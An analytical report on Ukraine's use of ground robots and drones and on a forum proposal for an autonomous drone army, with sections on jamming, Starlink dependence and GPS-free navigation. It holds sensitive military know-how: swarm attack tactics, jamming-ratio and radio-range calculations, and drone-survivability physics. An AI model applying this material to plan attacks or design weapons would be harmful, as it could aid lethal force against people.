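# Drone swarms and robot ground forces: could machines take and hold territory without centralised infrastructure?

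## What it means to take and hold ground, and how robots are controlled

A robot ground force is a military force that uses uncrewed vehicles for work infantry would otherwise do, such as carrying supplies and attacking or guarding positions. A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed machines, usually aircraft, that adjust to one another's actions rather than each being controlled by a separate operator.

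Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, which began in 2022, has made ground robots routine equipment. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 31,398 robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The great majority were supply runs, but on a few reported occasions robots and drones have captured Russian positions with no infantry present. Those captures make it a more practical question whether machines could replace human ground forces, and whether they could do so without command posts, satellites, depots and factories that an enemy could cut off.

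### Four tasks

Denying ground means stopping an enemy from using it. Taking ground means driving the enemy off it, and holding ground means keeping it against counter-attack. Occupying ground means exercising authority over it and the people who live there. The law has its own test for occupation, which is covered later.

Drones are very good at denying ground to an enemy. On the Ukrainian front they have created what the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, describes as a kill zone 20 to 50 kilometres deep, in which massed armour is suicidal. Soldiers survive there by hiding in small groups, with perhaps 10 to 30 active infantry per square kilometre of front. Each army denies the zone to the other, and in much of it neither can be said to have taken ground.

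*'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports an example of taking ground, in which two Russian soldiers surrendered in the summer of 2025 to ground robots and aerial drones piloted from miles away. The Ukrainian unit's commander called it the first capture of its kind, a claim the reporters found hard to corroborate. The best-known case of holding ground comes from the same corps. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) relates its officers' account of a single robot with a machine gun that kept a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours.

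There is no example of occupation by robots, so a historical one has to serve. Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2006) names France among the nations that defeat in battle brought under a conqueror's rule. After 1940 Germany had to govern French towns as well as garrison them, and Ukraine's robot units have reported nothing similar.

Success at denying ground does not carry over to taking and holding it, because denial works on people who move. A drone crew can wait for a soldier to leave cover, but if a defender stays underground, someone or something has to go in. Small Wars Journal's *Drones Are Game-Changing, But They Are Not the Answer* (2025) includes a standard example, Operation Goodwood, a British attack in Normandy in 1944. German defenders hid or moved away during the bombardment, then returned with few casualties and inflicted heavy losses on the British force that advanced behind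 it. The article also gives the recent example of Gaza, where the Israeli army had far more drones than Hamas and still had to send troops in.

To hold ground, a force must remain there after the attack, with ammunition and power, in a place the enemy now knows. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a Ukrainian ground robot on Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip on the Black Sea, where the robot engaged targets. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes the landing and the fight but does not report that the robot held a position afterwards.

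An occupying force also has to deal with the inhabitants. Eric Wesley, a retired US lieutenant general writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that soldiers will have to follow drones in until a drone can knock on a door or secure a city block. Wesley also argues that drones cannot seize or keep ground, citing a front line that moves by hundreds of metres a month. That is good evidence that drones make advances difficult. It is weaker evidence about ground robots, which Wesley barely discusses, except to suggest that autonomous ones might go ahead of the troops and draw enemy fire. Wesley also advises a counter-drone company, which is a possible conflict of interest.

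### Biddle's conditions for controlling territory

Stricter accounts of what "control" requires usually start with Biddle's book. *Small Wars Journal* reports three conditions from it: an army must destroy hostile forces while protecting its own combat power, take and hold ground, and "maintain the time to destroy hostile forces".

The first two match Biddle's text, but the third does not. Biddle's criterion is the time *required* to do the other two things, so it measures how well an army performs and is not a resource that the army must keep up. On this definition, an attacker is more capable if it destroys a larger force over a larger territory, with fewer casualties and in less time. A defender is more capable if it preserves its force and territory for longer and inflicts more casualties on the attacker.

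This matters because Biddle's criteria come in degrees and can conflict. A robot unit that takes three months to clear a village without loss of life has done well on casualties but badly on speed. Casualties are also an awkward measure when an army loses robots instead of soldiers. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier trapped for 33 days near Russian positions. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch the soldier, and the seventh succeeded. The rescue caused no human casualties, but whether an army can sustain such robot losses depends on how fast it can replace the machines.

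The *Small Wars Journal* article argues that Biddle's list neglects what comes after ground has been gained, and substitutes six requirements: taking terrain, retaking it, clearing it of enemies, holding it, sealing its borders and protecting its population. The criticism is only partly fair, because Biddle does include holding ground and defines defensive capability separately. But Biddle deliberately leaves out guerrilla war, and with it most of the work of occupation. Biddle's three criteria are enough for taking and holding ground, while border control and population protection are useful additions for occupation.

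The author's conclusion that drones fail all six requirements should be stated more cautiously. To meet each requirement, a force must satisfy two conditions, one of which is always control of the terrain. The author judges early on that drones cannot control terrain, so they fail every requirement, even though the author accepts that they could in theory defeat a counter-attack. That judgement rested on the observations that aerial drones cannot land and stay and that ground robots mostly carried supplies. The first still seems sound. The second is still true of most robots, but the 45-day position came after the article and is a good reason to reconsider whether ground vehicles can control terrain.

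Biddle argues that since 1918 competent armies have survived modern firepower through cover, concealment, dispersion, suppressing fire and small units that move independently. A new weapon can therefore look much better against troops who expose themselves than against troops who use these methods. All the combat reports from Ukraine are hard to interpret without knowing about the defenders. For example, a robot's capture of a bunker means little unless we know who was inside and what condition they were in.

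### The machines

Armies that fight with robots rely mainly on three kinds of machine. One is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera image, usually into a target, so most fly only once. Ukrainian units have moved from drones with 7-inch propellers to 9- and 10-inch models, which fly farther with heavier loads, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Crews can turn the same airframe into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by changing its attachments. Armies treat these aircraft much like ammunition. The Hoover Institution estimates that Ukraine uses up 9,000 drones of all types a day.

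The heavy bomber drone is a larger multi-rotor aircraft that drops its load and flies home to be used again. Scout drones find the target and pass its position to heavy bombers such as the Ukrainian-made Nemesis. Bidochko reports that heavy drones also deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition that some of the most forward positions receive.

Ground robots, or unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), run on wheels or tracks. They carry far more than aerial drones, last longer on a battery and work in weather that stops drones from flying. A typical Ukrainian model costs about $24,000, according to the Hoover Institution, and 77 of them cost as much as one conventional armoured infantry vehicle.

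Makers' specifications for ground robots vary widely. The tracked TerMIT weighs 280 kilograms, carries 300 kilograms, runs for up to 12 hours and travels at 10 kilometres an hour, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukrainian Armed Forces receive TERMIT unmanned ground systems*. The four-wheeled Varkhan can carry the same load 37 kilometres or travel 50 kilometres empty, and has a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline* (2026). Janes, a defence publisher, lists the Ark-1 at 12 kilograms, with a 15-kilogram payload and a range of 15 kilometres.

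Robots move more slowly at the front than these numbers suggest. In March 2026 a Bizon robot evacuated a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk, travelling about 12 kilometres each way. The round trip took 12 hours, an average of roughly 2 kilometres an hour, and an FPV drone hit the robot along the way. Washington Monthly (2026) visited a Ukrainian strike unit whose operators allowed five or six hours for three robots carrying explosives to reach a bunker.

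Some robots carry machine guns or grenade launchers, but most are unarmed. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the most enthusiastic users, about 95 percent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and only 2 percent are combat, according to Bidochko. Tencore, which makes the TerMIT and has delivered more than 4,000 robots, also says few are used in combat, though its co-founder told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*, that combat missions were growing from month to month. The Defence Ministry's monthly totals are therefore best read as a measure of haulage. Units also earn points towards new equipment for each successful mission they log, so they have a reason to log every one.

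### Who is driving

A person steers a remotely operated machine throughout, over a radio, satellite or fibre-optic link. A semi-autonomous machine does some steps with its own software, but a person still decides on attacks. For example, an FPV drone is semi-autonomous if the pilot picks a target and the drone then follows it through the last stretch of the flight. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and CSIS adopts this definition.

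These levels describe individual functions better than whole vehicles. Ukrainian firms sell navigation or target-recognition software on modules smaller than a bar of soap, and a unit can add one to a machine that a person otherwise controls. The Kinburn robot had AI-assisted targeting on a remotely operated gun. The term "autonomous" is also ambiguous. CSIS found that Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon and that Ukrainian sources often use the word to mean only "unmanned".

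Most ground robots in Ukraine operate at the lowest level of autonomy. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, reports that an operator must keep a constant link to the vehicle and that any autonomy tends to be limited to narrow tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions on a screen. When President Volodymyr Zelensky announced a robot-only capture in April 2026, The Decoder (2026) cautioned that "unmanned" did not mean "autonomous" and noted that people had steered the robots by remote control in a comparable attack in December 2024.

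The newest evidence shows only a small advance in autonomy. In November 2026, soldiers of Ukraine's Lava regiment reported what they called the world's first combat mission by a ground robot with integrated AI, which drove nearly 20 kilometres without operator intervention. They had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model of it, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). The robot drove semi-autonomously on this prepared route and selected no targets. The soldiers valued the software partly because it freed the operator to watch for mines and enemy drones.

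### Two questions, and a checklist

Even if machines can replace the soldiers at the front, an army may still need the people and installations behind them.

Ukraine's Third Army Corps wants to replace about a third of its front-line troops with robots by the end of 2026. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes one of its units, where mechanics prepared robots in a workshop and operators in a command centre used handheld controllers to fire a machine gun at a distant tree line. The robots took the place of infantry at the front, but many people were still needed to run them. RAND also concludes that remotely operated robots do not drastically cut the number of personnel an army needs, although the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. That is a large benefit for a country short of soldiers, but it does not make the force harder to cut off.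 Conversely, scattered infantry with their own drones and a week's supplies might fight on without a headquarters, though they would not be a robot army.

A dependency is central here if losing it would stop the whole force, not just one unit. Ukraine's current way of fighting with robots has seven dependencies to check against this definition.

- Control links. Some TerMITs carry terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service, and the Lava soldiers wanted self-driving partly as insurance against Starlink trouble. A local radio relay serves one unit, whereas Starlink is a single company's network.
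- Navigation and maps. Jamming of satellite positioning is widespread, and the operators whom *Washington Monthly* met were planning their route from satellite images.
- Command posts and operators. Even a robot that drives itself has, so far, had someone in a room deciding where it goes and when it fires.
- Shared data. Delta, the Defence Ministry's battlefield-awareness system, takes in tens of terabytes a day and puts a common map in front of almost every unit commander. Third Army officers told Ukrainian media that robots let junior officers decide more for themselves, with a shared live picture to work from. Decisions can thus spread downwards while the data they rest on stay central.
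- Depots, roads and power. Trucks bring supplies to rear distribution points, and smaller vehicles and robots take them on from there. A robot needs no food or water, but the one that held a position for 45 days needed a fresh charge every two days.
- Workshops. These have sprung up along the whole 1,200-kilometre front, so losing one hurts the units it serves and few others.
- Factories and parts. Domestic producers supplied 96.2 percent of the drones that Ukraine's forces used in 2024, yet China's ban on selling key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine still shaped what those producers could build.

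## A proposal for an all-robot army and the objections to it

*Drone Wars Endgame*, an early 2024 essay on LessWrong, a forum mainly about reasoning and AI, proposes a fully autonomous army that would, on paper, remove most of those dependencies. The army would use current or near-term technology and communicate through a mesh network, in which each machine relays messages for the others. Its goal would be to take unlimited territory, even against nuclear weapons and without control of the sky at high altitude. The essay acknowledges that much of the technology does not exist and invites readers to think about physical limits. The objections that matter are therefore about physics, cost and the enemy's response, rather than whether any army has such a force today.

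### The proposed force

Every unit can fly, and there are five types.

- Reconnaissance drones are the smallest and cheapest. They carry cameras, form the mesh and find targets for the others.
- Suicide drones are today's FPV drones with onboard AI. The author calls them optional.
- Sniper drones carry a rifle and fly fast and erratically, about 1,000 metres up, so that guns on the ground will miss them.
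- Missile drones carry one anti-tank or anti-aircraft missile each. They hide on the ground until a scout finds a target, then take off, fire and hide again.
- Logistics drones are the largest and most expensive, at perhaps $100,000. They carry ammunition and fuel, and a fuel cell or something similar lets them recharge the battery-powered units. They drive on wheels where they can, refuel one another and may leave hidden caches to extend the army's range.

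In the proposal, these machines would destroy an armoured vehicle armed with an anti-drone gun. Scouts locate it from beyond the gun's range, while snipers and missile drones approach from cover to cover. When they are 500 metres to a kilometre away, the snipers rise and fire at the vehicle's sensors with bullets and with shells that burst into an obscuring cloud. Before the cloud clears, several missiles arrive at the same instant from different directions.

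The plan has no headquarters, satellite or fixed depot, but it relies heavily on the logistics drone. According to one commenter, small battery drones fly for about 20 minutes at 70 kilometres an hour, or roughly 23 kilometres on a charge. The proposed campaign would cover 1,000 kilometres, so each drone would need more than 40 charges on the way.

If two such armies met, the author expects the defender to have a large advantage. A sniper drone on the ground can briefly leave cover to shoot, while an attacker in the air has no cover. The defender also doesn't need to stop every scout, only the logistics drones that try to cross a defended ring. The author therefore concludes that unlimited conquest is possible only against an enemy that has not yet built a comparable force. The author considers the period before rivals catch up dangerous, because states that misjudge their relative strength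 are more likely to fight.

### Can a drone dodge a bullet?

The claim that the sniper drone is safe from gunfire rests on a rough calculation. A bullet travelling at 1,200 metres per second takes 0.83 seconds to cover a kilometre, ignoring air resistance. In that time, a drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour moves 46 metres, which the author rounds to 50 and treats as a clear miss.

The 46-metre figure is correct, but a gun that tracks a drone on a steady course aims ahead of it, so that distance helps the drone only if the gunner fails to predict it. To avoid being hit, the drone has to change its speed or direction after the gun has fired, which shifts it from its predicted position by ½at², where *a* is its acceleration and *t* is the bullet's flight time. The essay assumes that a drone can reach 200 kilometres an hour in one second, an acceleration of 5.7 g, which would move it 19 metres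 from its predicted position.

A commenter on *Drone Wars Endgame* replied that no such drone exists. A Barrett .50-calibre rifle weighs 15 kilograms, and a drone able to carry it would add at least 35 more. To reach 50 metres per second in half a second, it would have to accelerate at 10 g. The commenter put the thrust-to-weight ratio of current drones at about 2, which allows 2 g at most, and the drone needs part of that to stay in the air. The commenter thought 1 g was realistic, after a delay of a few hundred milliseconds.

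The 10 g figure is harsher than the essay's assumption, but even 5.7 g is almost three times what a ratio of 2 allows. At 1 g the drone would end up 3.4 metres from its predicted position, or 1.4 metres if it took 0.3 seconds to respond. That may be enough to dodge a single bullet, but it is little protection against the 25- and 30-millimetre airburst rounds the commenter had in mind, which explode near their target.

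The drone is in most danger when it shoots, because in the proposal it hovers for half a second to aim. If a gun fired the instant the drone stopped, the bullet would arrive a third of a second after the drone moved off, by which time the drone, accelerating at 1 g, would have travelled about half a metre. That margin is small, although real guns also take time to react.

The author accepted that an advanced gun could shoot the drones down, and proposed treating such guns as armour and attacking them with missiles. Another commenter argued that an attacker could send more drones than the guns could engage. If three guns each change targets every quarter of a second and the drones are exposed for five seconds, the guns can engage 60 drones. An attacker who sends 70 gets ten through. Even at $100,000 each, 70 drones cost $7 million, compared with $72 million for three exported Abrams tanks.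 If the drones were exposed for ten seconds instead, the attacker would need 130, which at $13 million would still cost far less than the tanks.

A drone attack is less effective if the targets are cheap. A critic suggested scattering simple guns along the front and linking them to several radars well to the rear. The attacker would then use up drones on gun turrets instead of tanks, and losing one radar would weaken the defence without disabling it.

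### Aircraft above the supply line

The most damaging objection, raised by a commenter, is that attack aircraft at 40,000 feet could destroy all the logistics drones and then wait for the rest of the army to run out of battery power. Taking off would not save the drones, because a guided bomb can hit a target in flight, as when an American F-15E destroyed an Iraqi helicopter.

The author answered that logistics drones would be camouflaged and fly low over roads among cheap decoys. The commenter replied that flying low hides an aircraft from radar on the ground but not from radar above it, and that spinning rotors show up clearly even when the aircraft is stationary. The author then suggested decoys with a similar rotor signature and a redesigned logistics drone, closer to a small propeller plane. The commenter objected that a machine that must carry guided weapons into hostile airspace has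 the same design constraints as a modern attack aircraft, so it would probably end up as one, at a similar price. On this view, small drones would do most of the killing, but where they could go would depend on the air war.

History supports the commenter's view. Vernon (2025) writes in *Imagining the Drone Air Force* that the side in control of the air tends to win, because aircraft can disrupt supply lines, command and troop concentrations in ways other weapons cannot. Air combat also tends to be lopsided. The F-15, for example, has 104 kills and no losses since 1976. The war in Ukraine is a poor test of whether cheap drones could survive against a strong air force because, as another commenter noted, both air forces there are weak.

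Some of the essay's defenders replied that surface-to-air missiles such as the American Patriot now keep high-flying aircraft away. That is a good point about Ukraine, but it does not solve the proposal's problem. Missiles that reach high altitude are large and need large radars to guide them, and the proposal was meant to avoid such equipment.

A commenter objected that the drones would need fixed sites for maintenance and repair, which aircraft could bomb along with the factories. The author's fallback is for the attacker to stockpile drones for one to three years, strike by surprise and quickly cut a narrow corridor to the enemy's airbases before the aircraft could do much harm. Stockpiling would address the objection only for the opening invasion. The army would still depend on factories to build the stockpile beforehand, and it would have to win before the stock ran out.

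The same commenter said that drones cannot occupy territory and that the plan had no answer to infantry in buildings. The author proposed going around such infantry and cutting off their supplies, and said that conventional forces could enter mostly unopposed once the drones had destroyed the enemy's aircraft and armour. The plan would therefore still need human soldiers to enter the territory, unless threats to towns and cities made the enemy surrender first. The author acknowledged that attacking towns and cities would be a war crime.

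### Smart mines

Another commenter doubted that anyone could take unlimited territory, because the technology behind autonomous drones would also produce smart mines. A mine that can see and communicate should cost less than a drone, since it does not have to fly, and it is much easier to hide. Artillery shells could scatter thousands of them. The attacker's drones would pass overhead without detecting the mines, which would stay inactive until people or vehicles entered the area. The defender could keep adding more.

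In reply, the author argued that an army mostly controls territory if its drones can fly over it and logistics drones can follow, even if nobody can settle there. This is a very weak sense of control, because both sides would be denying the ground to each other without holding it, much as in the Ukrainian kill zone.

Another commenter gave a better reply, arguing that robots could clear the mines. Existing mines work, the commenter said, because people and crewed vehicles are fragile. No single hit would disable a robot with a motor in each wheel and its batteries and computers spread around the hull, and inflatable barriers could block the mines' line of sight to a cleared path. The first commenter answered that this was a robotic tank, and that some modern mines already launch anti-tank missiles. Nobody in the exchange gave prices, so it doesn't show whether laying such mines would be cheaper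 than clearing them.

Ukraine already uses a simple version of the idea. Isegoria's *Drone mining puts mines exactly where they are needed* (2025) quotes an account of heavy bomber drones laying TM-62 anti-tank mines on roads miles behind Russian lines. A TM-62 can destroy a tank's track or blow off a wheel. Reconnaissance drones then spot the stranded vehicle, and bombers and FPV drones destroy it before anyone can recover it. The mines don't have to be smart because drones watch the road. The method would work just as well against a logistics drone that had landed to save fuel and was driving along the road.

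### Links and software

The author wanted the machines in the mesh to communicate by laser, which is very hard to jam, but a commenter pointed out that nobody had a reliable way to maintain laser links between moving machines other than satellites. Hills, trees and the horizon would also block beams between low-flying drones. The author suggested relay drones circling at 1,000 metres over ground already secured, and cited smart electricity meters as proof that large radio meshes work. This is weak evidence, because the meters don't move and no enemy is trying to disrupt them. Several commenters preferred jam-resistant radio to lasers. The author was content with either, as long as it could eventually overcome jamming.

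Another commenter wrote that no software came close to meeting the requirements, at a time when self-driving cars barely coped with well-governed cities. The essay's defenders reasonably replied that a car must almost never fail, whereas armies have accepted cluster munitions with failure rates of 2 to 30 percent. Software has also improved since then, as the Lava regiment's self-driving robot showed. But that was one vehicle on a route its operators had already scanned, and a mesh would need far more capable software to plan and fight a campaign.

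Computing power was expensive too. One commenter estimated that a drone costing under $1,000 would need several processors at $25,000 each to analyse a complex target. One proposal was to put most of the processors on a larger "mother" drone, which would plan the attack for the others. A critic objected that if the mother drone could see the swarm, the enemy could see and shoot the mother drone. The reply was that the mother drone could hand out routes, reference images and targets beforehand and then stay out of sight. This works as long as the targets do not move much. It also gives the swarm a controlling node, which a mesh was supposed to avoid, although this node can move.

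### The 2025 update and the case for land vehicles

An update added to *Drone Wars Endgame* on 9 December 2025 still holds that current weapons, above all tanks, are obsolete, but it abandons much of the original design. Sniper drones have not been widely adopted. Missile drones look less favoured or obsolete, because an FPV drone is enough to destroy a tank. In 2024 the author argued that bombs were too slow and predictable to reach their targets, but now agrees that glide bombs remain effective. The author also now thinks that guns backed by radar could work, especially in defence. Of the three armed types, only the suicide drone, which the essay called optional, has become a standard weapon.

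Fibre-optic drones were the larger surprise. They trail a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands, so radio jamming does not affect them. The essay had predicted that jamming would fail because drones would operate autonomously, but a human still controls these drones. The author now asks whether onboard AI will ever fully replace the cable, since processors are expensive and a person can do the job. This is a serious doubt for a proposal that assumes full autonomy, though it may be temporary, because Ukrainian firms already sell small target-recognition modules.

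The update also suggests that ground forces could play a larger role, especially if humanoid robots become cheap, though FPV drones could still destroy them. Others on the forum had reached a similar view earlier. lsusr's *Postmodern Warfare* (2021) argued that a swarm of 10,000 small aircraft would have to be autonomous because the radio spectrum has no room for so many remote-control links. In the discussion that followed, one commenter predicted that most of the bigger machines would walk or roll, because a land vehicle can carry hundreds of kilograms of weapons and armour, while an unarmoured aircraft would last only seconds against guns aimed by computer. Another commenter replied that armoured aircraft would last no longer, and that smaller, quieter or more numerous drones might do better.

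Ukraine's experience partly supports each view. Unarmoured FPV drones do much of the striking at the front, so they evidently survive long enough to be useful, but ground robots carry the heavier loads. Wheels and tracks would ease the proposed army's battery problem, but they would also slow it down and expose it to mines and obstacles. At the 2 kilometres an hour that the Bizon robot averaged on its rescue near Pokrovsk, the essay's 1,000-kilometre advance would take about three weeks of continuous driving and lose most of its surprise.

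## Control links, jamming and onboard autonomy

Remote operation depends on two data streams, commands to the machine and video back to the operator. If the commands stop, a ground robot can halt and wait, although a motionless robot in the kill zone is an easy target. A drone in the air has less time because it has to land, fly home or carry on before its battery runs out. If only the video fails, the machine still responds, but the operator can't see where it is going. Armies send both streams by radio, fibre-optic cable or satellite, and increasingly add software that takes over when the link fails.

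### Radio and jamming

The radio frequencies that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits how far apart two antennas near the ground can be. Over smooth, open ground the limit in kilometres is about

4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where *h₁* and *h₂* are the heights of the antennas in metres. The formula adds up each antenna's distance to the horizon. It treats the Earth as a third larger than it is, because air bends radio waves slightly downwards and they reach a little past the visible horizon.

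If a ground robot's antenna is 1 metre high and the operator's is on a 4-metre mast, their line-of-sight radio range is about 12 kilometres, barely enough for the outward leg of the Bizon robot's rescue near Pokrovsk. A relay drone at 100 metres could be 45 kilometres from the robot and 49 from the operator. Hills, trees and weak transmitters shorten all these distances. The relay also has to be kept in the air, and covering the Bizon's 12-hour round trip with small battery drones that fly for 20 minutes would take 36 flights.

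Pilots can also lose an FPV drone when nobody is jamming it, because it descends below the radio horizon. A pilot 20 kilometres from the target with the same 4-metre mast loses contact when the drone is about 8 metres above the ground, just before impact.

A jammer doesn't have to silence the operator's transmitter. It only has to be stronger at the receiver, which for commands is on the robot. The jammer-to-signal ratio is the jammer's power at the receiver divided by the power of the wanted signal. In open air and with similar antennas, it equals

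(jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

If an operator 10 kilometres from a robot and a jammer 1 kilometre from it transmit at the same power, the jamming reaches the robot 100 times stronger than the commands. Some links still work when the jamming is stronger than the signal, for example by spreading each message over many frequencies, but they carry less data, so they suit short commands better than video.

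This arithmetic favours the defender. An attacking robot drives away from its operator and towards the enemy's jammers, so its link worsens as it nears its objective. A robot guarding ground close to its own lines keeps a better link because it is nearer its operator and farther from the jammers. A relay drone just behind the attacking robot helps by shortening the last hop that commands must travel.

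Jamming does not always succeed. QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a reprint of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, reports that a Ukrainian robot attack near Kharkiv in December 2024 suffered no losses to jamming, and credits careful planning and disciplined communications. But the essay also reports that Ukrainian operators now routinely launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes.

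### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming and works beyond the horizon, but its length limits the machine's range. Spools of 10 to 20 kilometres are common, and longer ones exist.

A robot uses up cable along its whole route, so if the route is a third longer than the direct distance, a 15-kilometre cable takes it only about 11 kilometres from the operator. The spool's weight also leaves an aircraft less capacity for explosives or batteries. A ground robot can carry the weight more easily, but its cable lies where other vehicles, or the robot itself on its way back, can run over it. RAND lists blasts, shrapnel and rough terrain as causes of breakage.

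Cable is the least centralised of the three links because nobody outside the unit can switch it off. But it does not reduce the number of operators, and it keeps them within a few hours' walk of the enemy.

### Starlink and the people who control it

A satellite link isn't blocked by the horizon because the satellite is overhead, and it resists ground jammers because the terminal's antenna points at the sky. Starlink, run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has more than 11,000 satellites. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* explains that Starshield, the military version, uses the same technology and operating infrastructure. Ukraine has tens of thousands of Starlink terminals along the front. *Starlink* (2026), in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, credits them with much of Ukraine's success with ground robots and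 supply drones. It also reports that Musk switched terminals off during Ukrainian operations in 2022 and 2023.

Starlink can fail without a political decision. On 24 July 2025, a global fault cut service along the whole front for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said crews flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025). Polskie Radio reported that another drone commander's unit postponed several missions. Militarnyi's *Global Starlink Outage* describes a later front-wide failure.

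The Russian army lost Starlink for much longer. According to the Warsaw research centre OSW (2026), its units had bought terminals through intermediaries and begun mounting them on attack drones, but on 5 February 2026 SpaceX cut off every terminal not registered in Ukraine. Russian commanders lost their live video, and soldiers resorted to radio, which the Ukrainians could intercept. Reporter.gr's *Η Ουκρανία περνά ξαφνικά στην επίθεση, με τη βοήθεια του Ίλον Μασκ* reports that equipment that relied heavily on Starlink, such as ground robots, became far less useful. Within a week Ukraine had retaken more than 200 square kilometres in its most successful offensive since summer 2023, according to The Insider's *No connection*.

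It is unclear how much of that success came from the cut-off. The Insider notes that Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February. But the fall began three days before SpaceX disconnected the terminals, when only a speed limit was in force, so the disconnection can't explain all of it. Ukrainian soldiers called the loss of Starlink decisive but acknowledged other causes. A Ukrainian ministerial adviser cited by OSW said that by 9 February Russia had begun mass deliveries of its own satellite terminals.

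On the night of 13 to 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones with Starshield terminals also began losing their links above 160 kilometres an hour. The speed threshold fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour the next day and rose again the day after, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that one commander's units lost more than $1 million worth of drones and stopped almost all operations for three days.

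Accounts differ on who ordered the limits on Starlink. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) attributes them to a White House request, while CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink* names SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk. President Trump has denied making the decision, and Musk has said that the Pentagon controls Starshield.

Ukraine's defence minister announced on 24 October that the links were stable at over 400 kilometres an hour. But in mid-November President Zelensky said interceptor drones were still losing contact above 161 kilometres an hour along the front and over occupied territory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Zelenskyy Says Starshield Restrictions Threaten Ukraine’s Energy Defenses Ahead of Winter* (2026). By 27 November the limits applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to military sources cited in Myronyshena's *Starshield speed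 restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (2026).

The only measured effect of the Starshield disruptions is small. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimated that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77 to about 74 percent in October, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems*. The disruptions seem to have affected strikes behind Russian lines more. In late November, the institute's Ukrainian sources described extra drone losses and cancelled missions, according to UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations*.

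Speed limits on terminals hardly affect ground robots, since even the Varkhan goes no faster than 20 kilometres an hour. But a provider that can restrict service by speed, place and type of account can also cut off slow terminals, as Russia found in February. It can do this along 1,200 kilometres of front at once, which no jammer can.

Losing Starlink has so far weakened both armies without stopping either. Both still had infantry in position who could keep fighting with a field radio or no link at all. A force of remotely operated robots would have no one in position to keep fighting, so Starlink would be much closer to a central dependency.

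### Finding the way without GPS

Satellite navigation is a separate dependency from Starlink. GPS signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a modest jammer can drown them out. A machine can work out its position in other ways, usually by combining several methods.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software adds these up to estimate how far and in which direction the machine has moved. This needs no outside signal, but small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimate 18 metres out after one minute and 1.8 kilometres out after ten. A ground robot can also count the turns of its wheels, which keeps the distance error much smaller, provided the wheels don't slip in mud.

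To correct the drift, a drone can compare what its camera sees with stored pictures of the ground. Ukrainian military intelligence thinks the V2U, a small fixed-wing Russian attack drone, does this, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the V2U also has a downward-facing laser sensor, which may match the rise and fall of the terrain against a stored profile. These inferences come from the parts of captured drones, which suggest how the V2U navigates but not how accurately. Picture matching is likely to struggle in darkness, smoke and fresh snow, over large fields that look alike, and wherever shelling has changed the ground since the pictures were taken.

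Ukraine has also built a local substitute for GPS. During Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive around Lyman in 2026, the Third Army Corps set up ground radio beacons that kept its drones flying through heavy GPS jamming, according to the retired Australian general Mick Ryan. A drone can work out its position from its distances to several beacons at known points. Because the beacons are far closer than GPS satellites, their signals arrive much stronger. The beacons are infrastructure that the enemy can locate and destroy, but they are not centralised, so losing one affects only the area around it.

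Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, already lets cheap FPV drones find their own way to an area and circle there until an operator assigns targets, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an *Economist* article reprinted in *The Straits Times*. The same article lists navigation without GPS among the next challenges for The Fourth Law, one of Ukraine's best-known autonomy companies, so the problem evidently remains unsolved for some cheap drones.

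### Driving over broken ground

A ground robot that knows its position still has to judge whether it can cross the next ten metres. It must decide whether grass hides a hole, whether a puddle is deep and whether a branch will bend or stop it. A drone flying above the treetops rarely meets an obstacle.

Ditches are especially hard to spot because a robot's camera is so low. From a height of 1 metre, a ditch half a metre wide and 10 metres ahead takes up about a quarter of a degree of the view. At 20 metres it takes up about a quarter as much. A TerMIT travelling at its top speed of 10 kilometres an hour covers 10 metres in under four seconds, which leaves little time to recognise the ditch and brake. Driving more slowly helps, but it gives enemy drones longer to find the robot.

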